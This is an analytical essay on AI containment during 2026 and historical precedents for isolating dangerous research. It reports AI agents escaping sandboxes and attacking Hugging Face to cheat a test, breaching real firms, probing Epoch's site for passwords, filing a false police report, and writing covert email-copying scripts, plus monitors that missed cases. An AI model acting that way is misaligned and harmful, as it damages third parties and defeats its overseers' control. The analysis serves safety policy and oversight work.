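Amodei is also open about wanting publicity. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them, so that those companies would copy them. If good practice spreads this way, a sincere company would publicize its restraint as much as an insincere one, so publicity can't show whether a company is sincere.

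What a company withholds is better evidence of its motives. Anthropic and OpenAI both blocked dangerous hacking help while selling access to their models for other uses. A shortage of computing power wouldn't explain this, since harmless requests can use just as much. But the restrictions also help the companies commercially, because they can sell the models without the capability most likely to cause a scandal. The companies probably added these restrictions for safety and kept them so narrow, and the delays so short, because of commercial pressure.

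OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain as marketing, because the company gave up a planned launch and admitted that its newest model was less honest than the previous one. OpenAI may have lost fairly little by doing so, since it expected better models soon. Customers also dislike an agent that lies about its work, so OpenAI might have held the model back as a bad product even if it had posed no wider danger.

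Future evidence could help show whether companies hold models back because of cost, marketing or safety. If the reason is cost, a company should release the model once it has enough computing power, whether or not its safeguards have improved. If the reason is marketing, the company should have no need to limit its own staff's access, since nobody outside would see it do so. Anthropic says it did limit staff access in November, which supports the safety explanation, though again only on its own word. Evidence that a company had held back a model without telling anyone would also help.

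The most useful step would be for a company to tell its embedded outside evaluators in advance when it plans to release a model and what test result the model must achieve, then let them publish what happened. Anthropic's current pause would be a good place to start. If a rival releases a comparable model before Anthropic's classifiers are ready, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping its standard and protecting its sales, and the evaluators could report whether the standard had changed.

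## Escapes from test environments in 2026 and the move offline

A company that keeps a dangerous model from the public still has to contain it during training and testing. In 2026 several developers and outside testers failed to contain models, and in October Anthropic and OpenAI took much of this training and testing off the live internet.

These failures happened in different ways, though news reports tend to call them all escapes. Some models broke through barriers that their developers had tested. Others used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. In a few tests, researchers had deliberately turned the internet on, and the models did things there that nobody had authorised. An open connection is fairly easy to fix once someone notices it, but a barrier that a model can break is harder to fix because the next model will probably be better at breaking it. TechRadar's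 *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, by a threat hunter at the security firm Forescout, adds that instructions to the model can't make up for either weakness.

Smaller incidents occurred in the spring. In March, developers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found one of their models trying to mine cryptocurrency after it had connected to an outside server without permission, according to ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026). In April, Anthropic described a test in which it had told an early version of Mythos Preview to try to leave its sandbox. The model succeeded, emailed the researcher and then, without being asked, posted details of what it had done on several public websites, as Tech Newsday's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* reports. Because Anthropic had ordered the escape, it is weak evidence about what models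 do unprompted, but it showed, three months before the attack on Hugging Face, that a frontier model could get out of its sandbox.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandbox was supposed to keep its models off the internet and, in most runs, to stop agents from communicating with each other. It had one opening, an internal service that supplied software packages. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a message for other agents on 12 May, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed both behaviors in late May, but the leaders who handled the security response in July didn't realize that the agents had a working message board.

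On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the package service. Staff rebuilt it, closed the gaps they had found and restarted the hacking evaluations. By 8 July agents were online again.

Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained some private data. They had already broken into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. They also turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that OpenAI had "lost control of a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure". OpenAI says that the attack did not affect its customers' data or its products.

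Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the main break-in began and 54 days after an agent first got online. OpenAI traced the attack to its models the next day and announced this on 21 July.

The agents were trying to cheat on a test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the answer they needed because they had read about the test online and wrongly concluded that OpenAI's grading would also check how they had found the answer. A few agents recognised that the attack was unethical and refused to join in.

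OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. This is the clearest break-out of the year and good evidence that a software barrier can fail against a model that is strong at hacking. But OpenAI also relied on the sandbox more than it needed to. It later found that the monitoring system it had by August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that a model was over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test when it ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. These are OpenAI's own estimates, made in hindsight, but they suggest that the attack was preventable without a perfect sandbox.

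### Connections left open by mistake

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the company's search of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all hacking evaluations that day, and by 24 July had found six runs in which a model got into the systems of three real organisations.

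All six used environments built by Irregular, the testing company. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access. The connection was actually open, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew. OpenAI has disclosed a similar mistake in an Irregular test.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and accessed several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. In the last, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real.

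The earliest of these runs was in April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact, and a sample can easily leave out something this rare. A reviewer who checked a random tenth of those runs would have had a 47 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the six.

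The full search also missed a case from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. An initial filter picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the company found no other case as serious.

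Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. In September it said it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs. Researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also replayed the run of the research model that had stopped on its own, and in most of the replays it continued the attack.

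So the models were reckless as well as misinformed. Even so, Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended. This is a strong argument for closed networks. The models didn't have to defeat any barrier, so an ordinary closed network, properly checked, would probably have contained them.

### Tests with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking evaluation. On 4 August it reported that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online. The National CIO Review's *Frontier AI Agents Are Testing the Limits of Their Sandboxes* says that the institute's agents tried, among other things, to introduce a security flaw into an open-source project. The institute was relying on the model to stay within its task, and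 no sandbox had failed, because nothing in the test was meant to keep the model offline.

According to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, the research company Trajectory Labs tested how agents using Google's Gemini handle an impossible task. It told them never to give up and to get the official answers to nonexistent problems, which it said came from a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI. On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' passwords and grading records.

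Epoch noticed the activity and set up a way for the agents to write to its staff. In three hours it received 487 messages and recorded 36,411 requests to a test address it had prepared. Both organisations later published accounts. Trajectory says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

The researchers then moved the experiment to a local copy of Epoch's site, but some of the agents recognised it as a copy and got back to the real one. A copied website gives a model somewhere harmless to work, but it doesn't contain the model unless the network around it is also closed.

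### What the companies changed in August

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI put safety research first when it moved Astra's paused work into more strongly isolated environments.

The company also began monitoring much more of its work. Detectors inside the model check every piece of text it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work. An hour is far better than 54 days, though a fast agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

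OpenAI estimates that monitoring a job adds about 20 per cent to the computing it uses, which is the most precise published figure for the overhead of containment. The overhead varies a lot between jobs, and the estimate leaves out engineers' time and delayed research.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes measures that dealt more with outside testers. The company paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier training environments. It also built a classifier that blocks an action when a model seems to be trying to leave its environment, then ends the task and alerts a person.

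Testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to keep them off the internet by default and check before each evaluation that they are offline. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision, and make sure the task is solvable. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the tester decide together whether they can reliably stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits.

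One of the new rules takes almost no effort to follow. Testers should tell the model "You should not access the internet" instead of telling it that it has no access. A model that has been told it has no access may treat a working connection as fake, but the instruction not to access the internet still applies when the model finds a connection.

A later experiment suggests that clear rules help a great deal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) describes Siren, a set of more than 1,700 weak-sandbox scenarios like those Anthropic used on Mythos 5.2. Recent Claude models looked or reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of cases. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2 per cent or less. That is still too high for a company running hundreds of thousands of tests to rely on instructions alone, but it makes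 sense to give them as well as closing the network.

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the earlier incidents. The new live classifier caught them reliably, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because it too accepted the model's claim that nothing was real.

Anthropic had been working on security since April, when it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. It blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. The company admits that this effort missed evaluations, especially outside evaluations, where models with their safeguards off were running on another organization's network.

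### The failure of 20 September

By September, OpenAI was training frontier models on its offline web copy. The copy and the network controls around it were meant to keep models off live websites, but on September 20 a research model reached the live internet. OpenAI had made a configuration mistake, but the model had to find and exploit it, so the case falls between a break-out and access left open by accident. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* describes the resulting access as limited. In the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, OpenAI names no outside victim and doesn't say how long the model was online.

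OpenAI paused frontier training and used teams of agents, run by its best hacking models, to look for weaknesses in its research environments. According to Kitson, the work used hundreds of billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, ways out of virtual machines and a hidden way for supposedly separate machines to communicate. OpenAI repaired what they found and contributed fixes to several open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, so other developers' sandboxes should benefit too. It resumed frontier training on 1 October.

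OpenAI says the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out a route that is difficult to exploit, or one that the monitors would notice. In the second case, safety depends on somebody responding to the alert in time. OpenAI also acknowledges that stronger models may find weaknesses that these agents missed. It has set aside computing power to keep attacking its own defences, and uses the results to decide whether training can continue.

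Models have continued to try to get around their restrictions. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model looked for another way to the internet after its permitted connection failed. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. Isolation limits the harm a model can do when it misbehaves, but doesn't remove its tendency to misbehave.

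### What went offline in October

Anthropic cut off internet access for its internal agent tests on 9 October, after its review had moved beyond hacking tests and found Claude models misbehaving on real websites while doing fairly ordinary work. After an error in a scientific tool hosted by a university, Mythos Preview exploited a flaw and ran commands on the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an online form despite being told to stop before submitting it. One model sent Philadelphia police a false murder report, according to UA.News' *Anthropic cuts off internet access for internal AI agent tests*. The report was flagged as spam and went no further. Southern (2026) points out in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that some of the cases came from internal use, not tests.

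Anthropic said the harm was minimal. It notified the government agencies whose sites were involved and briefed the White House. To its credit, it also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, even though the incidents were fairly minor. On 23 October OpenAI announced its own policy of training frontier models without live internet access.

The two decisions cover different parts of a model's development.

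| | Anthropic, 9 October | OpenAI, 23 October |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Outside the decision, though Anthropic is reviewing its training environments and fixing faulty ones | No live internet for frontier models, which use the offline web copy |
| Evaluation | No live internet for internal evaluations; some public tests dropped or moved offline | OpenAI says "most evaluation" doesn't need the live internet, which leaves exceptions |
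| Internal use | Agents are to move to isolated central systems with more monitoring | Outside the decision |
| Products | Still online | Still online |
| Condition for reconnecting | Anthropic is confident in its safeguards and monitoring | Better safeguards "justify broader internet access" |

The biggest gap is internal use, because neither decision takes a model offline while the company's own staff use it. Anthropic's planned central systems should help, but an agent isolated from other machines may still be online.

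The conditions for reconnecting are also vague. Engadget notes that OpenAI didn't explain what improvements it would need to see. Anthropic's condition amounts to being satisfied with its own work. Either company could restore access next month without breaking its word, and outsiders couldn't judge whether it had acted too soon.

Neither company has shown that it uses an air gap. OpenAI uses software to close its network, and in September a single wrong setting reopened it.

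Neither has published the full cost of going offline. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted about 14 and 11 days, but attributing all of that time to isolation would be misleading, because both pauses followed failures of isolation. A company that built the closed system before an accident would pay for the engineering and monitoring but wouldn't have to stop training suddenly.

Training offline may also do lasting harm to the models' performance. OpenAI sells a version of ChatGPT search that uses stored pages, and its help page advises against using it for work that needs up-to-the-minute information or a guarantee that a particular page is available. A model trained entirely on stored pages might be worse at handling a live website. OpenAI could measure this fairly easily by comparing similar models trained offline and online, while monitoring the online one very closely, but it hasn't published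 such a comparison.

### Other developers

Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have announced anything comparable. ETV Bharat lists Google and Meta among the companies that have reported agents going rogue, but gives no details of a Meta case. The Gemini incident happened at an outside research company, so it is weak evidence of how Google runs its own tests.

Less is known about Chinese developers. Besides the Alibaba case, The National CIO Review reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, used a leak in a sandbox to reach the code-sharing site GitHub. Anthropic found its cases only because it searched for them, and a company that doesn't search will have none to report. The longer list of American incidents therefore doesn't show that OpenAI and Anthropic are the most careless.

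This matters more as other models catch up. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to soon match its July models at hacking. Anyone who downloads an open-source model can test it in any environment, so the safety of those tests will depend on thousands of people with no experience containing anything dangerous.

### What would settle the matter

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated the behavior of OpenAI's models in the July attack and published their own report. Anthropic gave METR access to its transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, and allowed employees to share confidential information. These investigations helped, but they began after the damage and were mainly about why the models behaved as they did. To audit the containment itself, independent hackers with strong models of their own would attack the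 closed network before a dangerous model goes into it. The auditors should also visit outside testing companies, where all four of Anthropic's incidents began, and be free to publish whether they managed to break out.

The other thing to look for is a long period without an escape, but this would mean little unless companies agreed on what they must report. The rules should cover connections left open by mistake as well as barriers that a model broke, and set a deadline for telling the victims and the public. Companies should also say how many runs they searched for escapes.

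One year without an escape would be encouraging but not conclusive. A company whose defences allowed an average of two independent escapes a year would still have about a 14 per cent chance of a year with none. At an average of three, the chance falls to 5 per cent. A year without an escape at five similar companies would be much stronger evidence, if all five looked equally hard for escapes.

The count of escapes also needs to stay open after the year ends. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case, so a company that reported no escapes in 2027 should search its records again in mid-2028 before anyone relies on that report. By then it will probably be testing much stronger models, and the 2027 result will apply to them only if the company has kept attacking its own defences with models at least as capable.

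## Precedents in which researchers isolated dangerous work by their own choice

OpenAI and Anthropic moved their work offline after accidents. In 1974, a group of biologists asked their whole field to stop certain experiments before any accident, and the field stopped. This is probably the best precedent for the optimistic view of AI companies. The record in nuclear physics, computer security and virology is more mixed.

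### The pause on gene splicing

Recombinant DNA is genetic material made by joining pieces from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, heard of the plan from Berg's student Janet Mertz and phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and put off the experiment that autumn, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, a former director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of this research.

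By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to cut and join DNA, so many laboratories could attempt such experiments. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to stop the molecules from spreading. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other cells.

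The signatories admitted that they had little data on the danger and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had pioneered the technique and so had a lot to lose.

Cook-Deegan writes in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that nobody is known to have broken the pause. At least one company also followed it. Irving Johnson, who led research at the drug maker Eli Lilly, later wrote that work in his organisation had halted until the scientists met again.

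Having other work to do helped researchers keep to the moratorium. Stern's *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research* (1995) describes considerable advances during that time in methods for reading DNA and building genes from chemicals. Walter Gilbert of Harvard and Frederick Sanger of Cambridge, England, shared a Nobel Prize for the reading methods. Stern says the moratorium lasted two years, until the federal rules of 1976, but most experiments could resume after about seven months.

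That decision came in February 1975, when about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. On the third evening, lawyers told the scientists that the public would demand a say and that scientists might be liable for accidents. Fredrickson thinks this made them more determined to reach an agreement of their own. The next day they voted to resume most work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement. One was James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted to end the pause without detailed restrictions.

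### Matching containment to risk

In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) wrote that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and they described four levels of containment.

| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards that scientists can assess and expect to be minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
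| Low | New organisms that seem unlikely to be much more harmful than the originals | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth, staff-only access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something that causes disease or ecological damage | Gloves, filters, lower air pressure inside the room, organisms that multiply poorly outside the laboratory |
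| High | Potentially severe disease or ecological damage | Air locks, showers, treatment of waste and exhaust air, organisms that tests have shown to grow only in the laboratory |

They also wanted scientists to defer a few experiments altogether, because no existing facility was good enough. These included splicing DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product.

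The scheme's more original precautions concerned the organisms. Because rooms and procedures can fail, the scientists proposed working with bacteria too fragile to survive in nature, so that any that escaped through an open door or a spilled flask would probably die. Berg and colleagues thought this could make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude", provided that researchers rigorously tested the weakened organisms first.

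AI developers have no good equivalent of the weakened strains that biologists use, because a model that gets out of a sandbox is just as capable outside it. The closest is a model with its safeguards on. Evaluators who turn those safeguards off are in effect testing the dangerous version, so they have to rely more on isolating the test environment.

Berg and colleagues also wanted protection to be strictest at the beginning and to change as scientists learned more. AI companies mostly started with fewer barriers and added more as their models became more dangerous.

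### Federal rules and the race for insulin

Fredrickson doubted that voluntary compliance would last. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he recalls that by spring 1976 the Asilomar agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". In June NIH issued guidelines stricter than Asilomar's. They governed its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976). Other federal agencies then adopted them for the research they funded. Private companies could still ignore the guidelines, but most industries decided to comply, as Judith Johnson (1982) reports in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*.

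Researchers followed the rules fairly well. Cook-Deegan counts two known violations by those with federal funding. In the first, in early 1977, two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied rat genes, including the one for insulin, using a carrier that NIH's committee had approved but its director had not yet certified. They seem at first to have misunderstood the rules, though Cook-Deegan also mentions their competitive urge to use the best methods. The laboratory destroyed the insulin copies and repeated the work with a certified carrier that was less safe than the first. The laboratory's directors didn't mention the breach at a triumphant press conference in May, and a reporter for *Science* revealed it in September.

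The race to make human insulin shows how unevenly a containment rule can affect competitors. The strictest level, P4, covered work with human genes, and Stern compares the laboratory it required to a military biowarfare facility. In 1978 Gilbert's Harvard team took its experiment to Porton Down, a British military research site, and failed there. Genentech, a small private company, avoided the P4 requirement by building the gene from chemicals, and made human insulin first. Stern attributes Genentech's success mainly to its concentration on a few projects. Still, a competitor can gain time without breaking any rules by finding a method that is less strictly regulated.

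### Cambridge, Massachusetts

Harvard's plan for a laboratory at the second-strictest level, P3, alarmed some of its own biologists and many of its neighbours. On 7 July 1976 the Cambridge city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976) reports that it covered only P3 and P4 experiments. Later accounts in the Harvard student newspaper describe a ban on all recombinant research, but *Current Opinion* was written at the time, by activists who were complaining about how narrow the moratorium was. The council later extended it by a few months.

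The council also asked nine residents, none of them working researchers, to study the danger. According to a 2026 history by the local newspaper Cambridge Day, the group included a physician and a nun who worked as a nurse, and it met twice a week for four months to hear both sides, much as a jury would. It recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some additions.

In February 1977 the council agreed, 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the guidelines binding on every laboratory in the city, however it was funded. Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure, and the most hazardous class of experiments remained forbidden. The ordinance therefore covered laboratories that NIH did not fund, but only within Cambridge's few square miles.

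The rules didn't drive the biotech industry away from Cambridge. Biogen, a genetic engineering company, opened a laboratory there in 1983, and about 130 biotech companies now hold permits. Sam Lipson, who chairs the city's biosafety committee, thinks clear oversight was part of the appeal. He isn't a neutral judge, and having Harvard and MIT nearby surely mattered more, but the ordinance can't have been a great burden.

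Accepting limits lost the scientists some public trust. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, recalls people reasoning that researchers wouldn't accept limits unless the work was dangerous. An AI company might reasonably fear the same reaction if it announces that it is isolating a model.

The danger turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared. In 1981 NIH exempted most experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain that about 80 per cent of studies used. Cambridge Day reports that recombinant research has caused no known public health crisis anywhere. The low danger makes it hard to judge how well the containment worked, since a leak of something harmless would probably have gone unnoticed.

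### A reactor under the football stands

The scientists who built the first nuclear reactor also planned to isolate it, but changed their minds when doing so would have delayed them. In a chain reaction, each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that split more atoms. The American bomb project planned to attempt the first one in the Argonne Forest, about 20 miles outside Chicago. In autumn 1942 a labour dispute delayed construction there, so Enrico Fermi, the physicist in charge of the reactor, offered to build it in the city, in a court under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium.

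Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, approved. He explains in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that he didn't ask the university's president because the president could not judge the physics and would have felt obliged to refuse. Compton thought refusing would have been a mistake.

They were confident because a reactor that only just sustains its reaction gains power slowly enough for people to respond. Most neutrons emerge the instant an atom splits, but a little under 1 per cent emerge seconds later, and such a reactor depends on these late neutrons. Fermi's team measured the neutrons as the pile grew and could predict the layer at which the reaction would become self-sustaining. They had rods of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to stop it. One emergency rod hung from a rope beside a man with an axe, and three other men stood above the pile with a cadmium solution to pour over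 it.

On 2 December 1942 Fermi had the last rod pulled out a little at a time, comparing each reading with his prediction. The reactor reached about half a watt, and he shut it down that afternoon. The project took it apart a few months later and rebuilt it in the forest.

Fermi was right, but the team had abandoned isolation once it meant a delay of a few weeks. They believed they were racing Germany to a bomb. The Germans were no more careful about location. Their uranium experiment in Leipzig, also inside a city, had caught fire in June. Because the Chicago project was secret, nobody else in the city could object.

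An AI company could cite the reactor to argue for relying on good science instead of distance. To support that argument, it would need a measurement like Fermi's neutron counts, one that shows when a model is about to become dangerous and leaves time to stop it. Current evaluations are much less reliable than Fermi's counts, and agents can act in seconds.

### Software that attacks other software

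In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a self-copying program, or worm, onto the internet. He intended it to spread quietly. The worm checked whether a machine already had a copy, but administrators could fake that sign to keep it out, so Morris made it copy itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, and the copies piled up until machines slowed or crashed. The worm reached an estimated 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of those then online. A trial on a few machines disconnected from the internet would probably have exposed the mistake.

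Researchers who study hostile software now usually work in closed environments. They run a sample on a virtual machine, often with imitation internet services for it to contact, and wipe the machine afterwards. Insurance Journal describes the same habit among firms testing ordinary mobile apps. No central authority had to impose this practice, because the equipment is cheap and a careless analyst is likely to harm their own employer first.

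Malware writers also adapted to the laboratories. Some malware looks for signs of a virtual machine and stays harmless if it finds them. In 2017 the ransomware WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address and stopped if it got a response. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who halted its spread by registering the address, suspected that the check was meant to detect analysis laboratories, where a simulated internet may answer every request. An AI model that recognises a test creates a similar problem, even if nobody programmed it to recognise tests.

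In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the Cyber Grand Challenge in Las Vegas. Seven automated systems on an air-gapped network attacked one another's software and repaired their own without human help. A robotic arm carried discs of results across the gap so that the audience could follow. DARPA also wrote a special operating system for the contest. Attacks that worked on it would not work on ordinary computers, much as Asilomar's fragile bacteria were unlikely to survive outside the lab.

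Nothing is known to have escaped the network. DARPA had a great deal of control because it set the rules, paid the prizes and ran the network for a single event, but it gave up some realism. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software because the agency wanted repairs that people could use. AI developers face the same choice about realism whenever they test a model's hacking ability, and a model that learns to attack real software can use what it learns elsewhere.

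### How often laboratories leak

In the summer of 1978, less than a year after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker caught the disease in Birmingham, England. She was a medical photographer who worked on the floor above a university smallpox laboratory, and she died that September. A government inquiry concluded that the virus had probably travelled through a service duct, but a court later acquitted the university of safety offences, and the route remains disputed. An escape from a London laboratory in 1973 had led to two deaths.

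The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in three cities within a year of the end of its 2003 epidemic. In September 2003, a student in Singapore caught it from contaminated samples while working on a different virus. In December, a researcher in Taipei caught it after cleaning up a spill in a laboratory with the highest biosafety level. In early 2004, two researchers fell ill at a Beijing institute where staff had apparently failed to kill the virus before using it in a less secure room. The Beijing outbreak infected nine people and killed one researcher's mother.

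These accidents came from ducts, spills and faulty samples, in places whose staff knew that the material was deadly. Nobody has a good count of the laboratories and the hours they worked, so the exact failure rate is unknown. But even a very low rate adds up. Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 200 chance of a serious escape each year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one escape is about 5 per cent for one laboratory and about 92 per cent for a group of 50.

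This is a good reason to limit how many places do the most dangerous work, as well as to improve each one. After Parker's death, governments reduced the laboratories holding smallpox to two, one American and one Soviet. Health officials also had a second defence in the SARS outbreaks, because the virus spread slowly enough for them to stop it by tracing and isolating contacts.

### Whether AI meets the conditions

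In these cases, isolation worked best when few people had to agree, one body paid for most of the work, isolation was cheap, and those involved recognised a danger. Some of these conditions hold for AI.

There are few leading AI developers, probably fewer than the laboratories represented at Asilomar, and their executives could meet in one room. But there are far too many outside testers and users of open-weight models for an informal agreement to work.

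Biologists who defied the NIH guidelines risked losing the grants that paid for their laboratories. AI companies have no equivalent funder. They get their money from investors and customers, who may reward the company that moves faster. A few suppliers of chips and data centres could in theory attach safety conditions to their contracts, but several of them also invest in AI companies or compete with them.

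Stopping work for seven months, as the biologists did with some experiments, would probably be a much greater sacrifice for an AI company than training on an offline copy of the web. The precedents are therefore better evidence that companies would accept closed networks than that they would accept long pauses. But the Chicago reactor suggests that companies might reject even closed networks, since a team that believes it is in a decisive race may consider a delay of a few weeks too long.

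AI companies now broadly agree that a model able to break into other people's computers needs containment. They agree much less about larger dangers, but the biologists at Asilomar also disagreed about the size of the risk and still settled on precautions. The bigger difference is that later evidence showed gene splicing to be fairly safe, so NIH relaxed its rules and complying became easier. In AI, the evidence of 2026 has pointed towards stricter isolation, and isolating models may become harder as they get better at escaping.

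The biologists' 1974 letter also called for an international meeting early the following year, so a scientist who held back knew that everyone would soon review the pause together. OpenAI and Anthropic will each decide alone when to reconnect. They could instead agree on a date to examine the evidence with their rivals and outside experts, which would be one of the easier parts of the precedent to copy.

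## Precedents in which the law required testing in stages

Scientists could gradually stop following the Asilomar agreements because the agreements had no legal force. For medicines, genetically modified crops and self-driving cars, the law sets the order of testing, and a company must satisfy a public authority before it exposes more people to the product.

### Medicines

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new medicine without checking whether it was poisonous. In 1937 a Tennessee firm dissolved the drug sulfanilamide in a toxic chemical related to antifreeze to make a liquid that would appeal to children. More than 100 people died, many of them children, according to *Part II*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency sent nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to find the medicine. They recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons, and the rest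 caused the deaths.

The FDA had asked for a new law in 1933. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that by 1937 most of the arguments were over but Congress had stalled, and that the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide hastened the final vote. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA didn't object in time, the company could sell the drug.

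The new law protected customers much better than it protected people in trials. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market because she wasn't satisfied with the evidence that it was safe. But about 20,000 Americans had taken it by 1962 in an unregulated trial, according to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. The drug caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide.

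Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and they couldn't sell it until the FDA actively approved it. The amendments also tightened control over drugs still under investigation. AI companies' own rules also left a gap at this earlier stage, since they applied mostly at release.

A drug company today starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then sends the FDA the results and a plan for human trials, and the agency has 30 days to review them. The FDA can order a clinical hold if the risk to volunteers is unreasonable, though it rarely does. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, gives typical figures for the three phases that follow.

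| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers | Several months | Find tolerable doses and immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to two years | Learn more about side effects and look for signs of benefit | About 33% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | One to four years | Show whether the drug works, and find rarer or slower side effects | 25 to 30% |

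Multiplying these shares gives a pass rate of about 6 or 7 per cent for all three phases. Many drugs fail because they don't work, so the figure doesn't measure danger. Still, drug companies plan for most of their products to fail, whereas GPT-6.1 Astra is the only clear case of an AI company cancelling a finished frontier model's launch because of test results.

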